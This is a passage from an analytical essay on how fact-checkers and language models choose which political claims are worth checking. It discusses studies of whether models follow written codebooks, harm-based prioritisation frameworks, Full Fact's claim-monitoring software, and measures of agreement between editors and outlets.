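Longer criteria seem to help when they supply a distinction that the model lacks and the annotators actually used. Annotators also learn things nobody writes down. ClaimBuster's annotators learned from corrected practice sentences, while a language model gets only the written criteria. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), on auditing codebooks, makes the same point and adds that reference labels can follow conventions no reader could recover from the written rules.

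Adding context raised some scores and lowered others. Adding the four preceding statements to the fullest debate prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.927 to 0.872 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.862 to 0.528. Adding the speaker's name, title and party and the sentence's sentiment made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo's score, but gave Llama its best debate score, 0.819. In the governors' speeches, which are full of "I" and "we", adding the neighbouring sentences raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.563 to 0.727.

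Majer and Šnajder also ranked sentences by the probability of the positive label. Average precision on the debates was 0.951 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.878 for Llama. On the tweets, it was 0.552 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.350 for Llama. Nine of GPT-4 Turbo's top ten tweets were check-worthy, compared with two of Llama's.

None of the five datasets came from a fact-checking organisation, a limitation that Majer and Šnajder acknowledge. The most useful test of this view would give a model a newsroom's own criteria and compare its choices with those of the people who wrote the criteria.

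### Whether models follow the rules they get

Later studies are less encouraging. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) gave an expert annotator and 12 open-weight models the same definitions, based on ClaimBuster's three classes, to label claims from posts on a white supremacist forum. The best model agreed with the annotator at a kappa of 0.365, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Merging the two classes that are not check-worthy raised this to 0.483. Adding an example for each definition changed little. In *MultiCW*, fine-tuned models did better than language models prompted without examples.

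A model can also give the right answers without using the written criteria. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) raised the concern in political science that a model may rely on its own general idea of a concept and make little use of the definition in the prompt. For a newsroom, that would weaken the main attraction of written criteria, because editing them would barely change the ranking.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested this on news reports about one political actor's behaviour towards another. Their strict codebook counts announcing a hunger strike as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. Across four small open-weight models, fuller written rules raised the average F1 over 15 categories from 0.457 to 0.633. But when the researchers reversed only the order of the entries, 21.2% of the answers changed. On the simple question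 of cooperation or conflict, the fuller rules added little, raising the score from 0.893 to 0.914. Check-worthiness is also a two-way choice, but its boundary is much vaguer, so neither result applies directly.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) went further and swapped the definitions between labels, so that "march", for instance, might be defined as a rally. On news reports of protests, answers from Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, matched the new definitions 11% of the time and the original meanings 56% of the time. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. Fine-tuning strengthened the models' reliance on the original meanings.

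Supporters of written criteria can fairly reply that the swapping test doesn't reflect how newsrooms would change their criteria. No newsroom would define "march" as a rally, and an editor would be more likely to add a sentence about forecasts. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested swapped labels, not new boundaries between categories. Both studies also used mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger models may follow instructions better.

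The same study also found that examples people had already labelled helped more than written rules on two tasks. With the original definitions in place, adding the codebook to a prompt that listed only the labels moved Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.394 to 0.404 on manifestos, from 0.665 to 0.658 on protests and from 0.449 to 0.548 on political violence. Adding similar labelled examples raised the score to 0.551 on manifestos and 0.774 on political violence. When the researchers relabelled the examples to match the swapped definitions, the model followed the new definitions much more often. A newsroom that edits its guideline should therefore update its examples too, and test the result on sentences that people have labelled under the new rule. This takes less work than retraining, but people still have to label sentences.

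### Harm as the criterion

A guideline also needs criteria for importance. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) list Full Fact's criteria in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*. They cover matters of current public debate, topics that could make people's lives worse, claims with wide reach, claims that make useful case studies, and posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. A person can work with such a list, but it has no rule for a claim that meets one criterion and fails another.

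All 23 fact-checkers interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm*, who came from 15 countries, gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm, for example by provoking attacks or discouraging vaccination. Harm to society, such as from false claims about an election result, also ranked high, partly because interviewees expected it to lead to physical harm. They considered emotional wording too, and whether a claim supported a larger narrative. One mentioned a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in an anti-vaccination T-shirt, which is a joke by itself but can reinforce a movement.

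Interviewees also considered factors that had little to do with the claim, such as how long a check would take, whether it would bring readers to the site, and what partner platforms wanted. Some worked with platforms that paid by the number of fact-checks. Anyone writing a standard would have to include these factors or say that they left them out.

The researchers turned what they heard, along with earlier classifications of harm, into a questionnaire called FABLE. It covers social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. Its questions include whether a message contains a call to action, whether it questions trust in public institutions, and whether the people spreading it have a large following. The researchers suggest that language models could use the framework to produce structured explanations of harm. Four experts reviewed the questionnaire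 and liked it, but the researchers acknowledge that this is thin evidence.

FABLE deliberately produces no total score. The researchers compare a post claiming that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant with a candidate's accusation of sexual assault against a rival. The first may rate higher on believability and the second on fragmentation, so their order depends on the weight given to each dimension. The researchers conclude that people have to rank the kinds of harm and that no automated system can do it for them. Supporters of written criteria can accept this and write the weights into the guideline too, so that a politician who thought them unfair could at least see them.

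### Three questions about a false claim

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, sets a stricter test. Harm here means an injury to the interests of a person, a group or society that others can verify objectively. A false belief does not qualify, and neither does a moment of fear or anger. Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, examined 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, and looked for differences between those that led to harm and similar ones that did not. The resulting model asks three questions in turn:

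1. Would the claim, if people believed it, give them a substantively false understanding? Naming the wrong type of plane in a report of an air crash would not. Naming the wrong winner of an election would.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? A single believer was enough for the armed attack on a Washington pizza restaurant in the "Pizzagate" affair, but a damaging boycott needs thousands.
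3. Do those believers have the capacity and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeated?

Earlier research must also show that claims of the same kind have caused such harm. A few harms can occur even if nobody believes the claim. For example, a false story can distress a vulnerable person simply by appearing.

Suppose a candidate tells a local radio station, three days before an election, "Anyone who has moved house since January has lost their vote on Thursday." The electoral office confirms that people who have moved can vote at their old polling station, so the claim is substantively false. The answer to the second question depends on the harm, because one listener who believes the candidate can lose a vote, but hundreds might have to believe the claim to change the result. A fact-checker would look at the station's audience, online comments and calls to the electoral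 office. On the third question, only listeners who have moved and meant to vote can act on the claim, and only until Thursday. The model would find potential for direct harm to a specific group, and the deadline would put the claim near the top of the day's list.

Other claims are harder to classify. If a politician says one police station in three has closed when the true figure is one in five, one user of the model might call the difference marginal, since many stations have closed either way. Another might say it changes what voters think of the government.

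Cunliffe-Jones admits that it is hard to get different people and organisations to apply the model consistently. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found this problem when they studied a six-month trial in 2024 with Africa Check, Full Fact and the French news agency AFP. They also found that the model's questions made fact-checkers think more critically before pursuing a claim and helped them drop weak candidates quickly. When Full Fact later applied the model to 112 fact-checks of content that AI had, or may have, generated, its team added a review of every finding. Cunliffe-Jones wants independent researchers to compare the model's forecasts with what later happened, which would be a better test than users' impressions.

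### Choosing before anyone knows what is true

The first of the three questions is whether a claim is false, but fact-checkers choose claims before they know that. The trial therefore used two questionnaires, according to *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, published by CAMRI, a research institute at the University of Westminster. The first has seven questions, used when claims are selected, about whether a claim could cause harm if it were substantively false. Its findings are provisional. The second has fourteen questions and is used after the fact-check is finished.

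This removes the circularity at a price. The priority of a claim ought to depend on something like its expected harm:

expected harm = P(claim is false) × harm if it is false

The seven questions estimate only how much harm a claim would do if it were false, not how likely it is to be false. Suppose a health minister warns, on good evidence, that a batch of baby milk is contaminated. If the warning has a 2% chance of being false and a harm of 100 if false, its expected harm is 2. A rival's doubtful claim about bus fares, with a 60% chance of being false and a harm of 10, has an expected harm of 6. Ranking by harm alone would put the warning first, even though the bus fare claim has the higher expected harm.

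Supporters of this view can reply that accurate claims are worth checking too. CAMRI lists building trust in accurate information as one reason to check, whatever the potential for harm. Supporters could also estimate the first factor, for example from earlier fact-checks of similar claims. Using the speaker's record would be riskier, since it would rank some politicians' statements highest regardless of what they said that day. Asking the language model how likely a claim is to be false would amount to asking for a verdict, which Full Fact refuses to do. The 250 original claims, the 100 in the trial and Full Fact's 112 were all in some way false or misleading, so this evidence doesn't show how the questions sort a mixture of true and false claims.

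The second and third questions concern the audience, and a transcript contains almost nothing about who believed a sentence. Of Full Fact's 112 items, the team dismissed 17 because they were only narrowly inaccurate and 19 because the topic was inconsequential, which left 76. It dismissed another 24 because too few people believed them and six because the believers lacked the capacity and motivation to act, leaving 46 with a substantive potential for harm. A system that judged accuracy and topic perfectly but knew nothing about the audience would have flagged all 76, with a precision of 61%. The items were mostly fabricated videos and images from social media, so the precision may differ for speeches.

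Political speech makes the problem smaller in one respect. Every sentence in a televised debate reaches roughly the same audience at first, so reach cannot affect how claims are ranked until people start sharing clips. Newsrooms can also add viewing figures, comments and the date to the prompt. But interviewees in *Misinformation as a harm* relied heavily on local knowledge, such as which communities had a history of violence between them, and one fact-checker in France doubted that any tool could match it. A newsroom could have the model answer only the questions that the text can settle and leave the rest to someone who knows the audience, but that person would then decide much of the ranking.

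## The view that editors must choose and machines should only filter

Many working fact-checkers want people to contribute far more than local knowledge of the audience. They think a person must decide which claims matter, because the choice depends on the news, the context and what the newsroom can defend afterwards.

In Full Fact's *Why we fact check what we fact check* (2024), the charity's editor wrote that "deciding when to fact check something is an art not a science." The editor was explaining why the team had checked a story that Tesco sold carrots grown in Chernobyl. Before checking a claim like that, staff read the comments for signs that it has actually misled people. A score computed only from the claim's wording doesn't include that evidence.

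Another argument is that editors can be held accountable for their choices. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* notes that members of the International Fact-Checking Network promise not to concentrate unduly on any one political side and must explain each year how they keep that promise. An editor can explain why the prime minister's claim was checked before a backbencher's, but nobody can tell from a score of 0.91 alone why a claim was chosen. Supporters of written criteria would reply that a published guideline also provides reasons, but someone must still be accountable for the results of applying it.

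### Labelling claims and leaving importance out

In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) make the most detailed case for using machines only to filter claims and leaving the choice to editors. ClaimBuster had built importance into its labels, but Konstantinovskiy and colleagues thought importance was too subjective and dependent on context for that, and "best left to factcheckers". Importance also changes over time. Claims about the EU became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum, so a model trained on labels from before the vote would have underrated them.

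They also objected to scores on practical grounds, because nobody can know which sentences in a live programme will rank highest until it ends, whereas a yes-or-no label is available at once. They ruled out using the speaker's identity because Full Fact could not use it to select claims and stay impartial.

Full Fact's definition of a claim during the 2015 election, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", proved too loose. Fact-checkers proposed rules, looked for counterexamples, and tested several versions on volunteers. The team dropped a category for trivial claims because one person might call "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial while another might take it as a claim about the law.

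Eighty volunteers, recruited through Full Fact's newsletter, used the final scheme's seven categories to label 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of four British political television programmes. They saw each sentence with the two before it. The table covers the 4,080 sentences on which most volunteers chose the same category. The last column shows how well a simple classifier recognised each category.

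| Category | Example | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% | 0.83 |
| Other type of claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote." | 23.3% | 0.57 |
| Quantity, past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools." | 9.9% | 0.79 |
| Prediction | "The IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019." | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | 3.0% | 0.50 |
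| Correlation or causation | "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility." | 2.6% | 0.21 |
| Laws or rules | "The UK allows a single adult to care for fewer children…" | 1.9% | 0.07 |

The volunteers did not agree closely even when importance was left out. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.46 for the seven categories. Counting only quantities as claims, and setting aside predictions and personal experience, raised it to 0.70. Full Fact's fact-checkers cared more about not missing claims, so the team chose a broader definition that also included causes, laws and predictions. Alpha under that definition was 0.53.

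The definition and the training data also reintroduced judgments about importance. The broader definition classed "other" claims, such as those about voting records and opinion polls, as "not a claim", partly because volunteers often disagreed about them and partly because Full Fact seldom wrote about them, which is an editorial preference. In addition, 766 of the 1,570 positive examples used to train and test the classifier came from Full Fact's own database, so the classifier learned what a claim is partly from what Full Fact had thought worth recording.

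On the yes-or-no task, the classifier had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.83. The best version of ClaimBuster's method, retrained on the same data, had an F1 of 0.79. The test included only the 4,777 television sentences on which a majority of volunteers agreed. The researchers left out the other 1,527, which were presumably the hardest.

Full Fact then put the classifier into a tool that showed live transcripts with claims in bold. In four live sessions, the tool marked every claim that fact-checkers highlighted by hand, but they could see the bold text while they worked, which may have influenced their choices. One said the tool was most useful after a programme: "I no longer have to read the whole transcript, just the highlighted bits." Full Fact still assigned people to watch the whole programme or read the whole transcript, in case the classifier missed something.

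### From a broadcast to the morning list

Full Fact's current software, which it described in 2025, does much more than mark claims. If a radio station carries the opposition leader's speech about hospitals and police stations, the software collects the broadcast along with newspapers, television, online video, social media and Hansard, the official record of Parliament. It then transcribes speech and splits the text into sentences.

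Several models then add labels. One, trained on 10,000 labelled articles, assigns topics from a fixed list of 17. Another, a version of BERT that Full Fact fine-tuned on its own annotations, identifies the type of claim. "The hospital waiting list has doubled" would count as a claim about a quantity. The 2018 scheme kept predictions, but the software would probably discard the £900 tax forecast as one, so an editor would never see it. A further model records who made each claim.

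The software next gives each remaining claim a check-worthiness score. Every morning, fact-checkers see the highest-scoring claims grouped by topic. The waiting-list claim could appear under health. In one case, the list led fact-checkers to coverage that misreported a study on prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report.

Fact-checkers can also search everything the software collects, by keyword, speaker, party or type of source. The claim-matching tool originally compared sentences by converting them to lists of numbers. It often confused different people or places, so the developers added a component that recognises names. They later added a generative model, which needs fewer examples to learn a new language.

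Full Fact has begun using generative models to search long health videos for passages that make specific claims, give specific advice or use emotive language. The software ranks the passages, and fact-checkers watch the relevant ones. Full Fact found vaccine misinformation in a popular two-hour podcast this way.

Generative models now also help judge how important a claim is. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) reports that the system estimates a claim's potential harm with Cunliffe-Jones's three-question model, and that newsrooms can choose whether to rank claims by this estimate. When there is no direct evidence of what people believe, Cunliffe-Jones suggests judging believability from five features: plausibility, ease of understanding, repetition, emotional effect and the credibility of the source. Software can estimate some of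 these from text. But the system also weighs how wrong a claim is, and it is hard to see how software can do that without reaching the kind of verdict Full Fact refuses to ask a model for.

Full Fact counted 45 organisations in 26 countries using the tools in 2024 (Full Fact, 2024) and 29 in 14 countries in 2025. Google gave the charity more than £1 million in 2024 but withdrew its support in 2025.

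### How the people choose

Full Fact's staff also look for claims beyond the morning list. One person follows senior politicians from studio to studio each morning, and colleagues on a rota go through newspapers, websites and social media. Full Fact says choosing among the claims they find is "not an exact science". An error by the prime minister on national radio will usually come before one by a councillor on local radio. Besides reach and harm, staff consider how often a claim is repeated, whether they could get it corrected, and whether their recent checks cover a range of parties. The charity takes its main subjects, such as health, immigration and the economy, from a regular Ipsos poll on the issues that worry the British public, according to Full Fact's *How we fact check*. At least two senior colleagues review each article, according to its *How we use AI in our editorial work*.

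*RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated* reports that American editors told Haas about similar habits around the 2018 midterm elections. Eugene Kiely of FactCheck.org recalled that when 17 candidates sought the Republican nomination in 2016, the staff concentrated on the front-runners. "There are going to be people you don't even write about," Kiely said. FactCheck.org also did not publish checks of statements that turned out to be true.

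Live events show the division of labour most clearly. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes the first televised debate of the 2024 British election, between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. By polling day, staff and volunteers had compiled a 22,785-word document of earlier claims, verdicts and sources. Politicians make fewer new claims than people may think, so much of the work happens in advance.

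During an event, four to ten people share another document. One person enters each checkable claim in its own row, with help from the software's transcript. The software flags possible repeats, which the team looks at first. Several fact-checkers research claims and mark those they think worth covering, and at least two editors decide what to write up and review the copy. The team published more than 20 posts during the Sunak–Starmer debate.

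People also catch claims that no earlier check covers. In 2022 Liz Truss told the Conservative conference that she was the first prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school. A fact-checker started contacting former prime ministers' schools and found that Theresa May had attended one too. The claim contained no statistic and had little obvious potential for harm, so a system that looks for either might well have scored it low, but anyone who knew the politics of schooling in Britain would have seen that it was worth checking.

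Leaving all this to editors has a drawback. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, write that even diligent fact-checkers fail to catch potentially harmful claims before they spread, because they have no fixed way of setting priorities. Mevan Babakar, who worked on the 2018 scheme, made a similar complaint in *Full Fact secures $2 million Google AI grant to fight misinformation*, saying that staff chose the day's most valuable claim from "very limited information". Babakar hoped software would improve that information, and people could still make the choice.

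### Other newsrooms

Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024), in *Fact-checking automation*, found only five organisations that continuously used automation on political speech. Three of them, Full Fact, Chequeado in Argentina and Africa Check, shared technology. Newtral in Spain had built ClaimHunter, which looks for factual claims in posts from a set of Twitter accounts. The fifth, the Duke Reporters' Lab, tested its system with American fact-checkers.

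Duke's system, Squash, was meant for viewers. It transcribed the audio of a debate, used ClaimBuster to pick out claims, searched a database of published fact-checks for matches, and put a summary on the screen after a journalist had approved it. Because of transcription errors and poor matches, the developers tried a version called Gardener, which let a journalist choose from three possible matches. This was slower, but people were better than the software at judging whether two similar sentences made the same claim.

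Even with a better search, Squash could respond only to claims that someone had already checked, and viewers might take a missing correction to mean that a statement was true.

Factiverse, a company that sells claim-detection software, stays closer to the 2018 idea. Its *Spot emerging narratives before they're news* reports that the company extracted 368 checkable claims from six Moldovan election debates in one week and sorted them by theme for the fact-checking group Stop Fals. The group's staff went on television minutes after each debate. These figures are the company's own and do not show how many claims the software missed.

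### Filtering is also choosing

The Moldovan figures come to about 61 claims per debate. An editor could read them all in about ten minutes at ten seconds each, so software can find the claims and leave it entirely to people to decide which are important, as Konstantinovskiy and colleagues wanted. This does not work for a full day's news, because Full Fact's claim-type filter leaves tens of thousands of claims a day, and reading even 10,000 at that speed would take 28 hours.

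The software therefore has to cut further, which it does by judging importance. Several dozen claims a day reach Full Fact's staff. If the type filter left 10,000 claims and fifty reached the staff, the later steps would have removed 99.5% of the claims the software had classed as checkable. An editor who picks ten of the fifty has made a real choice, but from far fewer claims than the phrase "fact-checkers decide" suggests.

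David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, told Larraz and colleagues that the algorithms aim to replicate how journalists work. To that extent, the morning list applies the first view, that machines can learn from past decisions which claims to select, and the harm estimates apply written criteria. The editors then choose from the claims that remain.

Defenders of the system can reply that people filtered out far more claims before they had software. Full Fact found about 100 checkable claims a day before 2019, and it missed the rest because nobody on its staff was reading or listening to the material that contained them. Ranking all the material, even poorly, may still be better than carefully reading a small part of it.

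Their other reply is that editors do not depend on the list. They also have the morning interviews, the rota, the search tool and tips from readers, which in 2018 prompted about 30% of PolitiFact's checks and half of those in the Washington Post's Fact Checker. This is a good reply for prominent claims, since someone will probably hear what the prime minister says on breakfast television however the software scores it. It is weaker for the councillor on local radio, because staff are unlikely to be listening and a search helps only if someone thinks to look. If the software ranks the councillor's claim low, it may reach Full Fact only if a listener writes in.

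Corney is confident that this seldom matters. He told a group of German media executives in 2025, "We also don't miss things which are important," according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact-checking with AI*. A newsroom could test that by having editors read a random sample of the items the software discarded. The sample would have to be large. If one discarded item in a thousand deserved a check, Full Fact's software would miss about 240 a day, several times as many items as it shows its staff, but an editor who read 1,000 discards would expect to find only one. Reading 3,000 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one and would take a little over eight hours.

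## Whether people agree on which claims deserve checking

Editors in different newsrooms often pick different claims from the same speech. They may still share a standard that a model could learn or a guideline could state, if they differ only because each has time for a few checks. But if they disagree about what matters, a model can only imitate particular people, a guideline can only record one newsroom's priorities, and no editor's judgment has more authority than another's. Researchers have measured agreement in several ways, and the most obvious one is misleading.

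### How raw agreement hides disagreement

Suppose two editors each read the same 1,000-sentence debate transcript and pick 40 sentences to check. They have ten picks in common.

| | Ben picks | Ben passes over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Ana passes over | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two annotators made the same decision on 940 of the 1,000 sentences, a raw agreement of 94%. But each rejected three quarters of the sentences the other selected. Nearly all the agreement came from the 930 greetings, slogans and minor facts that neither selected.

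Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ana and Ben had each picked 40 sentences at random, they would both have picked a given sentence with probability 0.04 × 0.04, and both passed over it with probability 0.96 × 0.96. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.923. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. If each editor had picked half the transcript, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels.

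For *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), two researchers independently decided whether each of 513 PolitiFact checks of Donald Trump also appeared in a Washington Post database. They agreed on 92.8%, slightly less than Ana and Ben, but their alpha was 0.80. About three quarters of the checks were in the database, and this base rate made chance agreement much lower.

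The same disagreement limits the score any detection system can get. If Ana's picks are the correct labels, a program that reproduced Ben's picks exactly would have precision and recall of only 10/40, and an F1 of 0.25.

### Nine outlets and four debates

For *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, Gencheva and colleagues counted how many of nine outlets had checked each sentence in the four 2016 debates. Of the 5,415 sentences, 880 were checked by at least one outlet, but more than half of those, 492, were checked by only one. Two or more outlets checked 388 sentences, three or more checked 197, five or more checked 57, and all nine checked just one.

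Based on these counts, average raw agreement between two outlets was 94.8% and Fleiss' kappa was about 0.21, almost the same as for Ana and Ben. If one outlet had checked a sentence, the chance that another had also checked it was about 24%, well above the 3% or so expected if outlets had picked sentences at random.

Some of the disagreement reflects a difference in capacity. National Public Radio (NPR) checked 371 sentences and the Washington Post checked 95. Even if NPR had checked every sentence the Post did, their kappa would have been only 0.39. Gencheva and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the outlets' editorial lines, since no outlet was trying to check every claim that deserved it.

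A low kappa between outlets doesn't prove that their editors would disagree if they answered the same question about the same transcript. The volunteers who labelled television subtitles for Konstantinovskiy and colleagues did roughly that, and their alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.70 depending on the definition. But those definitions left out importance, which is probably what editors disagree about most.

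### Choosing claims and judging them

The evidence on whether people agree about what to check is very different from the evidence on whether they agree about what is true. Critics of fact-checkers often treat the first kind of disagreement as if it were the second.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and reported that both had checked only one in ten statements. The *Matching claims appendix* by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) gives the underlying counts for the 2016 presidential candidates. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks and the Post 325. Two raters compared the titles and found 77 pairs that clearly covered the same statement, or 7% of PolitiFact's checks and 24% of the Post's. Because the Post published fewer checks, even complete overlap would have covered only 28% of PolitiFact's.

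*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), by the same team, examined a much larger collection: the 11,639 fact-checks published by the rumour-checking site Snopes and the 10,710 published by PolitiFact from 2016 to August 2022. Software that compared the wording found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%. On Lim's hand-labelled data, a quarter of the software's matches were wrong and it missed 31% of the real ones. If it made similar errors on the larger collection, they would nearly cancel out, so the figure is probably about right. Snopes also covers many rumours unrelated to politics, which lowers the overlap without implying that the two sites disagree about which claims deserve checking.

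The figure was higher for the Washington Post, which tried to log every false or misleading statement that Trump made as president. Markowitz and colleagues found 77.4% of PolitiFact's 513 checks among the log's 30,573 entries. This is weak evidence of shared priorities, because the Post was hardly selecting at all, and more than a fifth of PolitiFact's checks were still missing. When the researchers searched two more selective sites for a random 100 of PolitiFact's Trump checks, they found 21 at FactCheck.org and eight at Snopes.

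Fact-checkers agreed much more closely on verdicts for the claims they shared. FactCheck.org and Snopes never contradicted PolitiFact on whether a statement in that sample was true. Among the 749 matches in the larger collection, Snopes and PolitiFact gave 521 the same rating. Lee and colleagues checked the other 228 by hand and found one real contradiction. Most of the rest came from different rating scales, a different focus, or claims that were similar but not identical. For instance, both sites found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

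Lim's early results had suggested less agreement. The abstract of the 2017 preprint, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52 for verdicts, which Lim considered much lower than social scientists accept. The preprint also reported that 14 of 70 shared statements had received opposite ratings. Poynter (2017) pointed out that Lim had split each five-step scale in half, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as contradictions. On the full scales, no statement was at the true end for one organisation and the false end for the other. The published version reports good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle, where politicians choose ambiguous words.

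Researchers have found high agreement on verdicts, but they can measure it only on claims that two organisations both checked. These may be the clearest cases, so the organisations might disagree more often about the thousands of claims that only one of them checked.

In November 2026, Arya and colleagues presented RealTiCheck, a system that uses language models and web search to collect evidence about a claim and decide whether the evidence supports it. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers assessed 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old and that nobody had yet settled, and the researchers compared the system's verdicts with theirs. At a well-balanced setting, RealTiCheck had an F1 of 0.83 on supported claims. On claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, its F1 was 0.87.

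Even professionals who look at the same new claim do not always reach the same verdict, and a system scores higher on the claims where they do. The fact-checkers were judging claims already in front of them, so these scores do not show whether they would have agreed on which of the 174 to check.

A better version of the test would give the seven a larger pool of claims, ask each to pick ten independently, and then compare their picks with one another and with the system's ranking. Time pressure, audience and editorial line would be the same for everyone, so any remaining disagreement would be about importance.

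### The claims nobody checked

Datasets built from fact-checkers' choices label every unchecked sentence as not check-worthy, including important claims that reporters had no time to check. Because of these false negatives, *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) rejects lists of past checks as a reliable guide to what is worth checking.

What this does to a trained model depends on how fact-checkers choose. Suppose they pick at random from all the claims that deserve checking, and manage to check a share *c* of them. A model trained on their choices then learns

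P(checked) = c × P(check-worthy)

If *c* is 0.25, a sentence that is certainly check-worthy gets a score of only 0.25, so a system that flags everything above 0.5 would flag nothing. But the order of the sentences would be unchanged, so an editor who reads down from the top of a ranked list would be unaffected.

A more serious problem is that fact-checkers do not choose claims at random. One of PolitiFact's criteria is whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong. In the Snopes comparison, only 11% of PolitiFact's articles rated a claim true or mostly true, versus 29% of Snopes's. A model trained on PolitiFact's choices would partly learn to detect claims that sound doubtful, and would rank an important claim lower if it sounded plausible.

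Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, treated the label of an unchecked sentence as unknown. Their method, which Wright explains more fully in a doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), first trains a model to predict which sentences have a positive label. It estimates *c* as the average score this model gives to sentences known to be positive. A second model then sees each unchecked sentence twice, once as check-worthy with weight *w* and once as not check-worthy with weight 1 − *w*, where

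w = (1 − c) / c × p / (1 − p)

and *p* is the first model's score for the sentence. With *c* at 0.25 and *p* at 0.2, *w* is 0.75, so the second model treats the sentence as three-quarters check-worthy. Wright and Augenstein also tried a version that turns the most confident cases into full positives.

Treating missing labels as unknown improved results on two related tasks, finding Wikipedia sentences that need a citation and finding rumours on Twitter. On seven political speeches, it lowered mean average precision from 0.330 with ordinary training to 0.188, or to 0.267 in the version with conversion. One possible reason is that the method assumes claims are selected at random, which poorly describes political fact-checking. Another is that the test speeches are missing labels in the same way as the training speeches, so a model that learns to find overlooked claims is penalised for finding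 them.

Wright and Augenstein ranked all the sentences in the speeches by the votes of 15 models and had two experts relabel the top 100. The published precision and recall imply that 28 of those sentences were labelled check-worthy in the dataset, whereas one expert marked 74 as check-worthy and the other marked 90. The precision of the same list is therefore 28%, 74% or 90%, depending on whose labels are used. When the researchers ran the same test on the Wikipedia and Twitter data, the experts' labels matched the original ones closely, with an F1 of about 0.85.

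The speeches also contained nearly identical claims with opposite labels. In one speech, a sentence saying that "our unemployment rate is the lowest it's been in so many decades" was labeled not check-worthy, while another saying that new unemployment claims were "near the lowest we've seen in almost half a century" was labeled check-worthy. The two statistics are different, and a newsroom might reasonably cover both sentences with one article. But these labels give a model contradictory training examples with almost the same wording.

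This test overstates the number of check-worthy claims that fact-checkers missed. The experts used a broad definition, "an assertion about the world that is checkable", which covers factual claims regardless of their importance. Some of the extra sentences were probably checkable but unimportant. The experts also disagreed on at least 16 of the 100 sentences, even though they only had to decide whether each could be checked.

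Recall is unreliable for a different reason. It is measured only against the check-worthy sentences that somebody labelled, and fact-checkers probably label the conspicuous ones first. A system could therefore have high recall and still miss less obvious claims that no reporter noticed.

### What each view can still claim

Old fact-checks do not reveal one professional standard, but models trained on them can still aim to predict which sentences outlets would check. *ClaimRank* (Jaradat, Gencheva and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on the nine outlets' choices that can imitate any one of them or predict whether at least one would pick a sentence. The model in *A Context-Aware Approach* predicted whether at least one outlet would pick a sentence fairly well. At least one outlet had checked about 60% of its top 50 sentences per debate, compared with 40% for ClaimBuster and 16%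 for a random order.

A list of claims that at least one outlet would check suits a tool that makes suggestions. It is less suitable for deciding which claims are most important, because a sentence that one outlet wanted to check counts as much as one that eight did. Developers could use the number of outlets as a graded label, but only 57 sentences in the four debates had majority support.

Low overlap between newsrooms is less of a problem for written criteria, since each newsroom can have its own guideline. PolitiFact asks whether a statement is significant and likely to be repeated, FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance, and Snopes goes mainly by readers' interest. Two organisations that follow these rules will choose different claims, and anyone can read why. This approach still needs evidence that two people using the same guideline make the same choices. Newsrooms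 in Europe, Africa and the Middle East that have tried Cunliffe-Jones's harm model since 2024 could provide it by having two staff members separately answer the model's questions about the same claims. If their agreement, measured by kappa, were low, a language model that matched one of them would disagree with the other.

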